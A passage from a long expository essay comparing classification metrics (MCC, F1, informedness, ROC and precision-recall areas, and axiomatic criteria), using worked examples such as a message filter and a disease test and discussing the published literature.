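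Macro F1 answers the two original objections without giving up F1, but it has no fixed chance level. Calling all five samples resistant gives a macro F1 of 0.444, and a reader needs to know that to see how bad 0.375 is. Moctezuma Tan and colleagues concede that MCC is better for judging whether a model does better than random.

Researchers in other fields have accepted the case for MCC. *HoarePrompt* (2025), a study of language models that judge whether programs are correct, follows Chicco and Jurman's advice and uses MCC as its primary measure because missed bugs and false alarms are both harmful. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review article, calls MCC the most robust measure for imbalanced resistance data and cites the scores from case A1 as its evidence. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single invented example in which 91% of the cases are positive,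 while the review is concerned with rare resistant strains.

Most of the broader evidence does not compare MCC with F1. *SoftMCC* (2026) cites two recent empirical studies as showing that MCC and measures based on precision and recall are often more reliable than accuracy or ROC summaries on imbalanced data. This is evidence against accuracy, but not against F1, which is itself based on precision and recall.

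### Empty rows and single cases

MCC is undefined when a row or column of the confusion matrix contains only zeros, because the formula becomes 0/0. This happens whenever a classifier flags everything or nothing. *The MCC-F1 curve* (Cao, Chicco and Hoffman, 2020) plots MCC against F1 as the threshold moves, and has to leave out both ends of the threshold range because MCC is undefined there.

Chicco and Jurman's 2020 paper handles the undefined case by replacing the empty cells with a tiny number ε and letting it shrink toward 0. If a classifier flags everything, FN and TN both become ε. The numerator is then proportional to ε and the denominator roughly to √ε, so MCC goes to 0, which is a sensible score for a classifier that gives every case the same answer. In their 2025 comment, they instead leave the value undefined and say that this alerts the student to a problem. Either convention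 works for a person reading one result, but a program that averages MCC over many test sets needs a number for each.

The convention is less sensible when the test set has only one class. If all 1,000 messages are harmless and the filter passes every one, the 2020 paper sets MCC to 1, but if the filter wrongly flags even one message, MCC drops to 0.

A similar jump can happen when one total is very small but not zero. Chicco and colleagues give an example with 90,000 true positives, no false negatives, 10 false positives and 1 true negative. MCC is 0.30, although the classifier is barely better than a rule that always answers "positive". If it had also misclassified the one true negative, it would have matched that rule and MCC would be 0. A single case out of 90,011 therefore changes MCC by 0.30, compared with 0.24 for one healthy person in case A1.

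*Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) warns that MCC can fluctuate widely during training if a model's predictions are very unbalanced. By contrast, MCC varied little from run to run in Hermary and colleagues' test with random predictions, even with 1% positives. The difference probably comes from how often the classifier gives each answer. MCC jumps when one of the four totals under the square root is close to zero, and random predictions keep the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases well away from zero.

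Reporting the uncertainty is part of the remedy. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, note that studies often compare MCC values without confidence intervals. The distribution of MCC across repeated samples is often skewed, so a symmetric interval can be wrong. One of their methods converts MCC to a scale that is stretched near −1 and 1, computes the interval on that scale and converts it back.

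### Prevalence and rare positives

MCC also changes with prevalence. If only 10 messages in 1,000 are harmful and the filter keeps the same recall and false positive rate, its MCC falls from 0.698 to 0.34, while its F1 falls from 0.727 to 0.26. Chicco and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against comparing MCC values from different datasets. In their example, a classifier with recall and specificity of 0.7 scores 0.4 on balanced data, while a better one, with both at 0.8, scores 0.3 on data with 5% positives. To compare classifiers across datasets, they recommend informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate.

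The same dependence makes low values of MCC hard to interpret. Chicco and colleagues describe a disease test that finds 100 of 101 sick people and clears 94,900 of 99,900 healthy ones. Its MCC is only 0.136, but they warn readers not to mistake this for random guessing, since the test is very informative. The MCC is low because so few people are sick that nearly all positive results are false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.02. Yet in the 2025 comment, Chicco and Jurman describe an MCC of 0.135 as "similar to random chance" for a classifier that recognised only one of six negatives. The meaning of an MCC of 0.135 depends on prevalence, unlike that of an MCC of 0.

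Some critics say that MCC is unsuitable for imbalanced data. Zhu (2020), in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset*, reports that it "deteriorates seriously" on such data, despite its reputation as a balanced measure that works even if the classes differ greatly in size. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never mind the metrics*, reply that this description of MCC seems to come from Wikipedia editors and not from its peer-reviewed advocates. That defence is a little too generous to those advocates, because Chicco and Jurman's 2020 paper introduces MCC as "unaffected by the unbalanced datasets issue", and the paper on the MCC-F1 curve, which Chicco co-wrote, makes nearly the same claim that Zhu attacks.

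A falling score isn't necessarily a fault, because precision really does get worse when positives become rarer. The more serious problem appears when someone uses MCC to choose a threshold. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two overlapping groups of cases and made the positive group steadily rarer. At each step they picked the threshold with the highest MCC:

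| Share of positives | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.767 | 0.899 |
| 10% | 0.579 | 0.964 |
| 5% | 0.513 | 0.976 |
| 2.5% | 0.399 | 0.988 |
| 1% | 0.315 | 0.994 |

The two groups overlap equally in every row, so the positives are no harder to recognise at 1% than at 30%. But at 1%, the threshold with the best MCC misses more than two thirds of them. F-beta has the same problem. From the first row to the last, recall at the threshold with the best F-beta score falls from 0.871 to 0.429 for β = 1.5, and from 0.612 to 0.183 for β = 0.5. So this is a reason to distrust both measures rather than to go back to F1.

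Holzmann and Klar propose a modified MCC with a parameter that limits how far recall can fall. In one setting where 1% of cases are positive, the threshold that maximizes the modified score has a recall of 0.704 and a specificity of 0.929. Among 100,000 cases, this threshold yields about 390 more true positives than the one chosen by ordinary MCC, but also roughly 6,400 more false alarms, or about 16 for each extra positive. Neither version of MCC contains the information needed to decide whether that trade is worthwhile. It could be for a deadly disease with a cheap follow-up test, but the extra false alarms may be too many for a moderation team that has to read every flagged message.

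The ordinary MCC is clearly the wrong guide for choosing a threshold when researchers collect positives and negatives separately, as they often do. The share of positives in the data then reflects how many of each they gathered. Changing those numbers can change which threshold has the best MCC, even if the disease and the classifier stay the same.

### Which errors the coefficient hides

MCC doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. Here are three classifiers tested on the same 100 positives and 100 negatives:

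| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| C | 5 | 55 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

B misses more than half the positives, and C raises false alarms on more than half the negatives. They have the same MCC because the coefficient treats the two classes alike. The same symmetry keeps MCC unchanged when the classes swap names, so it can't have that property without also scoring B and C equally. F1 does separate B from C, but only because it favours recall over specificity on this test set, which may or may not be what the user wants.

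All three classifiers make 60 errors, yet A has the lowest MCC. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that MCC equals a score based on the average cost of errors, multiplied by a factor that grows as the classifier's answers become more lopsided. A flags half the cases, B a quarter and C three quarters, so the factor is larger for B and C. The paper criticises this behaviour, arguing that giving one answer more often than the other is neither good nor bad in itself.

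An advocate of MCC could defend the bonus on the grounds that B is right 90% of the time when it flags a case, compared with 70% for A, which matters to someone who acts only on flags. But B is right about only 63% of the cases it leaves unflagged, compared with 70% for A. Whether B is better depends on which answers people act on.

Moctezuma Tan and colleagues illustrate this point with a hospital ward where resistant strains are rare but missing one can be deadly. They would judge a model there by its recall for resistant strains, which makes C the best of the three classifiers and B the worst, though all three have the same MCC. They prefer to ask students to imagine being the doctor before choosing a measure.

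## The case for scores that do not move with prevalence

On the hospital ward, recall is calculated only from the resistant samples and the false positive rate only from the susceptible ones, so neither depends on how common resistant strains are. Precision, F1 and MCC combine both groups, so they change with the share of resistant samples even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Some researchers therefore prefer scores built only from those two rates.

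### From prevalence to precision

Take a test set of n cases, a share p of them positive. The classifier finds R × p × n of the positives, where R is its recall, and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × n of the negatives. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and n cancels:

Precision = R × p/(R × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, derives the same formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easier to use as a ratio:

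true flags per false flag = (R/FPR) × p/(1 − p).

For a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, R/FPR is 18. If half the cases are positive, it produces 18 true flags for each false one. If a tenth are positive, there are nine negatives for each positive, and the ratio drops to 2. This is how the classifier would do on 100,000 cases:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 | MCC | Informedness |
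|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0.667 | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.360 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.122 | 0.85 |

Informedness, or J, stays at 0.85 because neither recall nor the false positive rate depends on the mix of cases.

The table assumes that the extra negatives are as hard to recognise as the old ones. When the message filter's test gained 9,000 harmless messages that were easy to recognise, F1 stayed stable, while informedness rose from 0.756 to 0.796.

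### What blind guessing earns

An earlier paper by Powers, which shares the title *Evaluation* with Van Rijsbergen's chapter, writes F1 as

F1 = 2 × recall × prevalence/(share flagged + prevalence).

If a classifier flags every case, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.667 when half the cases are positive, 0.953 when 91% are, as in case A1, and 0.020 when 1% are. Powers's later report gives this F1 as equal to the prevalence, but that is the precision. Flagging cases at random gives a lower F1 than flagging everything, because a random guesser's F1 rises with the share of cases it flags.

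An F1 value therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the prevalence. A score of 0.70 is slightly better than flagging everything at 50% prevalence, much worse at 91% and far better at 1%. In the table, F1 falls from 0.923 to 0.035 but rises from 1.4 to 17 times the flag-everything score, so someone could use the same classifier to show either decline or improvement.

### Powers's case for informedness

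Powers argues that F1 rewards guessing, and that developers of language software commonly raised the F1 of a parser or tagger by replacing a statistical method with a guess. For example, the word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10%, so some taggers called it a noun every time. This gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.90 for nouns.

Compare that with an imaginary tagger that looks at the sentence and gets 81 of 90 nouns and 8 of 10 verbs right:

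| Tagger | F1 for nouns | Accuracy | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "noun" | 0.947 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Uses the sentence | 0.936 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The guesser has the higher F1 score, even though it never looks at the sentences. The other tagger would have the higher F-beta score with β = 0.5, but the guesser would still score at least 0.90 at any β.

The example is less one-sided than Powers suggests, because the guesser also makes fewer mistakes. If every wrong tag does equal harm, always answering "noun" is the better policy. Informedness gives the right ranking if the aim is to tell nouns from verbs, but the wrong one if the aim is to minimize wrong tags.

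Powers explains informedness through betting. A fair bookmaker sets the odds so that guessing earns nothing in the long run, and informedness is the edge of a gambler who knows something. For the message filter, with a prevalence of 10%, one set of fair stakes would be:

- win 5 for catching a harmful message, and lose 5 for missing one;
- win 0.56 for passing a harmless message, and lose 0.56 for flagging one.

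Random flagging breaks even at these stakes, while the filter wins an average of 0.756 per message, equal to its informedness. The score stays constant as prevalence changes because the stakes change too. At 10% prevalence, a miss loses nine times as much as a false alarm, and at 0.1% it would lose 999 times as much. Informedness therefore gives more weight to each miss as positives become rarer, whether or not misses do more harm in practice.

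Peirce published the measure in 1884 and Youden in 1950, before Powers renamed it. Medical researchers know it as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as J, with chance at 0.5. The classifier in the first table has a balanced accuracy of 0.925 in every row.

### Markedness and the cost of checking flags

Informedness compares how often the classifier flags cases from each true class. Markedness is the share of positives among flagged cases minus the share among unflagged ones, which equals precision plus negative predictive value minus 1. For the message filter, markedness is 0.667 − 0.023 = 0.644.

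MCC has the same sign as informedness and markedness, and its magnitude is their geometric mean. For the filter, MCC is √(0.756 × 0.644) = 0.698. In the first table, MCC declines only because markedness falls from 0.852 to 0.018, while informedness stays constant. Powers recommends informedness when a classifier is judged against labels treated as the truth, and MCC when neither set of labels is treated that way, as when two people label the same cases.

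Precision, recall and F1 are equal when a classifier flags exactly as many cases as there are positives. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare classes, sets its thresholds to flag that number. If 0.17% of card payments are fraudulent, it flags the 0.17% that its model scores highest. Its F1 values therefore equal its recall, except when ties at the threshold change the number flagged.

The strongest reply to Powers is that informedness does not show what share of the flags are false, which whoever has to check them needs to know. In the last row of the first table, where prevalence is 0.1%, the classifier flags 5,085 cases, and 98% of the flags are false. Its informedness is 0.85, the same as when 95% of its flags were true. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) gives the same warning about any score based on the false positive rate, because even a low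 rate can mean many false detections when negatives dominate.

A test with low precision can still be useful. In the disease test that Chicco and colleagues describe, where informedness is 0.94, a positive result raises a patient's chance of being sick from 0.1% to 1.9%. A negative result lowers it to about 0.001%, so the test is good at finding people who don't need further examination.

Informedness can also pick a classifier that few users would want. Suppose a stricter classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.001. On 100,000 cases, the two compare as follows:

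| Prevalence | Classifier | True positives | False positives | F1 | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Original | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.923 | 0.850 |
| 50% | Stricter | 40,000 | 50 | 0.888 | 0.799 |
| 0.1% | Original | 90 | 4,995 | 0.035 | 0.850 |
| 0.1% | Stricter | 80 | 100 | 0.571 | 0.799 |

Informedness ranks the original higher at any prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, however, the original produces ten more true positives but also 4,895 more false alarms. F1 changes its ranking between the two settings, which would be right for most users.

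### When the test set's prevalence means nothing

Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC by default, but their abstract, as quoted by Lovell and colleagues, lists three exceptions. Informedness may be better when the test set's prevalence is unrepresentative, when the classifiers were tested on different datasets, or when the aim is to find out how close a classifier is to random guessing.

The first situation is common in medicine. Researchers often take data from a hospital's current patients, then recruit healthy people for comparison. With 100 patients and 100 healthy people, the classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 0.947. With 900 healthy people, it has a precision of 0.667. Neither number applies to a clinic where 1% of visitors have the disease.

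The clinic can calculate its own precision, 0.154, by putting its prevalence into the formula. It needs both recall and the false positive rate, because informedness alone does not determine precision. A test with a recall of 0.86 and a false positive rate of 0.01 also has an informedness of 0.85, but its precision at the clinic would be 0.465.

Informedness removes the effect of prevalence when comparing classifiers tested on different datasets, but not the effect of how hard the cases are to classify. If one laboratory tested on severe cases and another on mild ones, the first may report a higher recall even if its test is worse.

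Chicco and colleagues illustrate the third situation with students who take a yes/no exam, copying some answers from the professor's key and guessing the rest. Expected informedness equals the share copied, whatever the proportion of "yes" answers in the key. A student who copies half the answers and tosses a coin for the others therefore has an expected informedness of 0.5. If half the correct answers are "yes", MCC is also 0.5 and F1 is 0.75. If only a tenth are "yes", MCC drops to 0.33 and F1 to 0.375, although the student copied just as much.

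These arguments concern a finished classifier with a fixed threshold. In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, Li (2024) instead trained new models at each prevalence. Li made 156 versions of a dataset on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with reoffending rates from 8% to 83%, and trained five kinds of model on each. F1 rose with prevalence. Informedness changed too, peaking when the classes were about equal in size. Li flagged everyone with a predicted probability above 0.5. When few people reoffended, the models rarely predicted a probability that high, so recall fell almost to 0.

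ROC AUC, which doesn't use a threshold, stayed nearly flat. It also gave the most stable rankings. The variance of a model's rank across the 156 datasets ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 under ROC AUC, from 0.60 to 1.31 under informedness, and from 1.26 to 2.21 under F1. Li takes stability as a sign of a good measure, which is reasonable if one model is best at every prevalence. But the example of the stricter classifier shows that the best choice can depend on prevalence, and when it does, a measure that never changes its ranking must rank the models wrongly at some prevalence.

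### Precision-recall curves and ROC curves

People have the same argument about curves that cover all thresholds. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class, not on prevalence. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) is usually computed as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each positive. A classifier with no skill has a ROC AUC of 0.5 and a PR AUC about equal to the prevalence.

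Textbooks and papers often recommend the PR AUC when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, warns that ROC AUC can be deceptive then. *VAE-Inf* gives the same advice and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015).

Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. The ROC curves were identical. At one point on the curve, the classifier found 500 positives in both cases, but false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600, so precision fell from about 75% to 25%. They also built two classifiers with the same ROC AUC of 0.8 but different PR AUCs, because one was much better at putting positives at the very top of the list.

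Their real example is software that searches genomes for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. One program, RNAmicro, had a ROC AUC of 0.858 on a dataset where 7% of candidates were real genes, and 0.886 on a second dataset where 0.8% were. Its PR AUC fell from 0.559 to 0.054. RNAmicro had the best ROC AUC of five programs on the second dataset, but MiRFinder had twice its PR AUC. A biologist who planned to test the top candidates in a laboratory would have learned little from the ROC AUC.

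Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve does not conceal information. Precision can be calculated from a point on the curve and the prevalence, using the formula at the start of this section. In one of their simulations, the same point gives a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They see the ROC curve as a description of the classifier itself, and the precision-recall curve as a description of its performance on one particular dataset.

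They also show that subtracting the chance level from the PR AUC, or dividing by it, cannot remove the effect of prevalence, because the effect depends on the classifier. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision divided by prevalence for each complication it predicts. This ratio measures the gain over random ordering, but its maximum is 2 for a complication that half the patients develop and 100 for one that 1% develop, so it is a poor guide to which complication the model predicts better.

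Sometimes researchers can change the dataset instead. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when a trained agent has entered unfamiliar conditions, about 67% of the raw recordings come from after the change, so a detector that guesses at random would have a PR AUC of about 0.67. The benchmark matches the times of the positive and negative cases, which lowers the chance level to about 0.5. Even so, its main score is ROC AUC, with PR AUC secondary.

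ROC AUC has its own weakness, because anyone who can choose the negatives can inflate it by adding very easy ones. Richardson and colleagues demonstrate this on software that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to a target. When they added randomly chosen negatives, ROC AUC stayed the same and PR AUC fell. When they added only very easy negatives, ROC AUC rose and PR AUC stayed the same. Similarly, informedness rose and F1 stayed the same when the message filter's test gained 9,000 easy messages.

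For people who care only about the top of the list, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the ROC area only up to a false positive rate of 0.1. This partial area separates classifiers that the full area can't, but the limit is too high for their own example of a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. A false positive rate of 0.1 would allow nearly 10,000 false alarms, so the researcher would need a limit of about 0.001.

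### Which ranking mistakes matter

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain the difference between the two areas without referring to rare positives at all. Take each positive's score in turn as the threshold, and note the false positive rate and the share of all cases flagged. Then

ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR

PR AUC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR/share flagged).

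Precision is calculated by dividing by the share of messages flagged, which is small near the top of the list, so false positives there affect average precision more. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are harmful. If the top message is harmless and the second is harmful, swapping them raises average precision by 0.05. Swapping a harmless message in 99th place with a harmful one in 100th raises it by only 0.0001. ROC AUC rises by 0.0011 in both cases.

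McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that fixing a higher mistake always improves PR AUC more, which is a little too strong. Suppose a ranked list has ten harmless messages, then four harmful ones, then one harmless one and one harmful one. Fixing the lower of its two mistakes raises average precision by 0.0042, while fixing the higher one raises it by only 0.0018. The general tendency is still clear, and it supports their main conclusion that the choice of score should depend on which mistakes matter to the user.

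They recommend PR AUC when false alarms are expensive, as when a company picks a few molecules for costly experiments. They recommend ROC AUC when nobody knows yet how people will use the model, and when misses are harmful, as in cancer screening. The recommendation for screening is weaker than it sounds, because the mistakes that matter most there are positives ranked near the bottom of the list, and ROC AUC gives them no extra weight. It suits screening better than PR AUC only because PR AUC gives those mistakes less weight.

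PR AUC can also favour one group of people over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly chose the changes to a model that most improved its overall PR AUC. The model got better for the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it got worse for the 1% group. When they chose changes by ROC AUC, the model improved for both groups. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew as the gap in prevalence widened.

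They then searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call PR AUC the better measure for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only works that don't make the claim. The usual citation is a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which says precision-recall curves can be more informative but doesn't recommend the area under them. A curve lets a reader look up the precision at a chosen recall, but the area averages over thresholds nobody would use.

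### Comparing classifiers and forecasting their use

Specifying the purpose resolves much of this dispute. A researcher comparing classifiers from different datasets needs scores that don't depend on prevalence, such as informedness or ROC AUC, and datasets that contain similar kinds of cases. Someone predicting results in one clinic or on one website needs precision at the prevalence there. Richardson and colleagues accept this, and call the precision-recall curve highly informative for comparing classifiers on the same dataset. Saito and Rehmsmeier say that test data should ideally have the same class proportions as the population.

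A rough estimate of prevalence can be enough to choose between the two classifiers. F1 ranks the stricter one above the original whenever fewer than about 28% of cases are positive, so a user who accepts F1's weighting of errors and expects a prevalence between 0.1% and 5% can choose the stricter one. Predicting how many false alarms it will raise for each true positive requires a better estimate, because that number falls from about 1.2 to 0.02 as prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%.

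## The case against any single number

A clinic can work out its own precision from a test's recall and false positive rate, but not from informedness, the difference between the two, because many pairs of rates give the same value. Every score that turns a confusion matrix into one number loses information in this way. Christen and colleagues therefore say nobody should report F1 without precision and recall.

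### Three classifiers with the same F1

They illustrate the point with three results on 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive. The labels in the first column are added here for convenience:

| Classifier | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 195 | 12 | 105 | 688 | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Middle | 250 | 100 | 50 | 600 | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.769 |
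| Eager | 280 | 148 | 20 | 552 | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.769 |

The cautious classifier misses more than a third of the positives but raises only 12 false alarms. The eager one finds 93% of the positives, but about a third of the cases it flags are negatives. Most users would prefer one to the other, and the right choice depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do.

The tie is not a coincidence. For a fixed test set, rearranging the formula for F1 gives

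FP = (2/F1 − 1) × TP − number of positives.

Here the bracket equals 1.6, so any classifier with FP = 1.6 × TP − 300 has the same F1. The eager classifier has 85 more true positives than the cautious one and 136 more false alarms, or 1.6 extra false alarms per extra true positive. Classifiers with this F1 can range from a recall of about 0.63 with almost no false alarms to a recall of 1 with 180 false alarms.

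Other scores break the tie, but they don't agree on the winner:

| Classifier | Accuracy | MCC | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.883 | 0.716 | 0.633 |
| Middle | 0.850 | 0.663 | 0.690 |
| Eager | 0.832 | 0.669 | 0.722 |

Any single number has the problem, not just F1. Hand and colleagues point out that once the numbers of positives and negatives are known, a confusion matrix has two degrees of freedom. These are how many positives the classifier finds and how many negatives it wrongly flags, and one number can't describe both.

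### The elastic ruler

A more specific complaint about F1 concerns how it weighs precision against recall. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, show that this harmonic mean is also an ordinary weighted average. The number of true positives equals R × (TP + FN), and it also equals P × (TP + FP). Replacing the 2TP in the numerator of F1 with the sum of these two expressions gives

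F1 = ((TP + FN) × R + (TP + FP) × P)/(2TP + FP + FN).

The two multipliers add up to the denominator, so

F1 = wR + (1 − w)P, where w = (TP + FN)/(2TP + FP + FN) = P/(P + R).

The weight on recall, w, is the number of positives divided by the combined number of positives and flags. It is 0.592 for the cautious classifier, 0.462 for the middle one and 0.412 for the eager one.

Christen and colleagues find it unacceptable for the relative importance of precision and recall to change with the classifier, and compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler. The relative importance should come from the problem. Nobody would call recall twice as important as precision when judging a neural network but half as important when judging a random forest.

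The exchange rate between precision and recall varies even more than these weights suggest. Christen and colleagues take it to be w/(1 − w), which equals P/R, but that holds the weights fixed, and they change as soon as recall does. Differentiating F1 gives

- effect of a small gain in recall: 2P²/(P + R)²;
- effect of the same gain in precision: 2R²/(P + R)².

A small gain in recall therefore raises F1 by (P/R)² times as much as the same gain in precision. The ratio is 2.10 for the cautious classifier and 0.49 for the eager one. One more percentage point of recall would raise the cautious classifier's F1 by 0.0070, while one more percentage point of precision would raise it by 0.0033.

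A defender of F1 can reply that every average that rewards balance behaves like this. Under the geometric mean the ratio is P/R, and only the ordinary average with fixed weights keeps it constant. Van Rijsbergen intended this behavior. Under his assumption of diminishing returns, extra recall should count for more for the cautious classifier because it has high precision and low recall.

The ruler metaphor is also an exaggeration. Two classifiers with the same precision and recall always get the same F1, whatever method produced them. F1 applies one rule to every classifier, much as a progressive income tax charges people different rates under a single schedule. The remaining objection is that a formula sets the weights on precision and recall, and a user may not agree with them.

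Christen and colleagues suggest that such a user take the ordinary average of precision and recall, weighting the two equally unless there is a reason not to. This average is 0.796 for the cautious classifier, 0.774 for the middle one and 0.794 for the eager one. But, as with the message filter, a rule that flags everything scores much better on the ordinary average than on F1, here 0.65 compared with 0.46.

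Hand and Christen propose a different remedy, which is to set the thresholds so that every classifier flags the same number of cases. This makes w the same for all of them and the comparison fair, but it also makes the choice of measure irrelevant. If two classifiers flag equally many cases in the same test set, the one with more true positives has higher precision, recall, F1, MCC and informedness. Christen and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy also conflicts with another reasonable requirement. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, a user may want to flag every case above the same probability, and different classifiers will then usually flag different numbers of cases.

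Comparing methods at equal flag counts can still show differences that a plot of F1 against the threshold hides. Hand and Christen tested four ways of deciding whether two records describe the same publication, using 286,141 pairs of records with 16,532 true matches. The methods gave different weights to authors, titles, venues and years. When F1 was plotted against the similarity threshold, two of the curves crossed at about 0.7, but a similarity of 0.7 means different things under different methods. Plotting F1 against w removed this problem by comparing methods that declared the same number of matches. One method was best when w was below about 0.55, which corresponds to declaring more than roughly 13,500 matches. Above that value of w, two others were each best over part of the range, and the fourth was never best.

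### Whether F1 is the probability of anything

Precision and recall each estimate a probability that a user might want to know, but Christen and colleagues object that F1 does not. They class F1 as a useful construction, like a student's grade point average, rather than a measure of a real property, like a person's height. This also casts doubt on averaging F1 over several test sets.

F1 is the probability of an event, though hardly one that anybody needs to predict. Suppose a drum holds one ticket for each positive case and one for each flagged case, so that every true positive has two. For the middle classifier, that makes 300 + 350 = 650 tickets, and its 250 true positives account for 500 of them. The chance of drawing a true positive's ticket is therefore 500/650, or 0.769, which equals F1.

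The Jaccard index counts each case only once. For the middle classifier it is 250/400, or 0.625. In Hand and colleagues' example of a COVID-19 test, it is the number of infected people who test positive divided by the number of people who are infected, test positive or both. This proportion is much easier to explain than a harmonic mean.

The Jaccard index doesn't solve the other problems. It ranks and ties classifiers exactly as F1 does, so the cautious classifier (195/312) and the eager one (280/448) both score 0.625. It also ignores true negatives.

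### What axioms can settle

Some researchers have tried to choose a measure by first agreeing on the properties that it should have. Sebastiani proposes eight, and F1 lacks five of them:

- correcting any mistake raises the score;
- the score changes smoothly with the numbers of true positives and true negatives;
- random guessing has the same expected score on every test set;
- flagging everything and flagging nothing each have a fixed score on every test set that contains both classes;
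- swapping the two classes leaves the score unchanged.

F1 lacks the first property because it is 0 whenever there are no true positives, regardless of the number of false alarms. It lacks the second because of what happens on a test set without positives. If the classifier flags nothing, F1 is 0/0. Some researchers set it to 1 and others to 0, and Sebastiani complains that most don't say which they chose. If it is set to 1, a single false alarm lowers the score to 0. Such test sets are not rare. In a well-known collection of Reuters news stories, 25 of the 115 topics researchers normally use have no positives.

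The other three properties that he proposes are that the score has a fixed range, that it is always defined, and, as a weaker demand, that it is defined for either all classifiers on a test set or none. His own measure, K, has all eight:

- K = recall + specificity − 1 if the test set contains both classes;
- K = 2 × specificity − 1 if it has no positives;
- K = 2 × recall − 1 if it has no negatives.

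The first line is informedness, and the other two cover the cases where informedness is undefined. If all 1,000 messages in a test are harmless and a filter wrongly flags one, K is 0.998, while F1 is 0.

This is a sensible repair, but K, like informedness, doesn't show what share of the flags are false. The axioms are also open to dispute. Sebastiani finds it odd that F1 stays the same when the number of true negatives grows a millionfold, but people who grade search engines want that behavior. He concedes that the axioms are not equally compelling, and that symmetry between the classes is probably not fundamental. The two axioms about guessing and trivial rules make a score easier to interpret on its own, but they matter less for ranking two classifiers on one test set, where both face the same baseline.

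In their 2025 paper, Piérard and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using different axioms, which concern what makes a ranking of classifiers meaningful. Every F-beta score, including F1, satisfies these axioms, but the ordinary and geometric averages of precision and recall do not.

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, prove that no measure can have all the properties on their own list. Three of them conflict:

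- monotonicity: correcting a mistake raises the score;
- constant baseline: random guessing has the same expected score, however many cases the guesser flags;
- distance: the perfect score minus the actual score behaves like a distance between two sets of labels.

The proof uses a test set of n cases with a single positive. Let S be the perfect score, x the score for one miss and one false alarm, y the score for one hit and one false alarm, and z the score for one miss and two false alarms. A guesser who flags one random case scores S with probability 1/n and x otherwise. A guesser who flags two scores y with probability 2/n and z otherwise. A constant baseline makes the two expected scores equal. Multiplying by n gives

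S + (n − 1)x = 2y + (n − 2)z.

Now take the sets {a}, {b} and {a, b}, which Powers used to show that one minus F1 is not a distance. The direct distance from {a} to {b} is S − x. The route through {a, b} has two legs, each of length S − y. The direct distance can't be longer than the route, so S − x ≤ 2(S − y), which means that 2y ≤ S + x. Putting this into the equation above gives

(n − 2)x ≤ (n − 2)z.

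So x ≤ z for any n above 2. A second false alarm would not lower the score, which contradicts monotonicity.

The theorem is only a limited objection to single scores, because most comparisons of classifiers don't rely on the distance property. Gösgens and colleagues want that property for cases where the test labels only approximate the truth, since it limits how far a score against flawed labels can be from the score against correct ones. For two classes, MCC has every property on their list except distance. Its arccosine is a distance, ranks classifiers in the same order as MCC, and has an approximately constant baseline.

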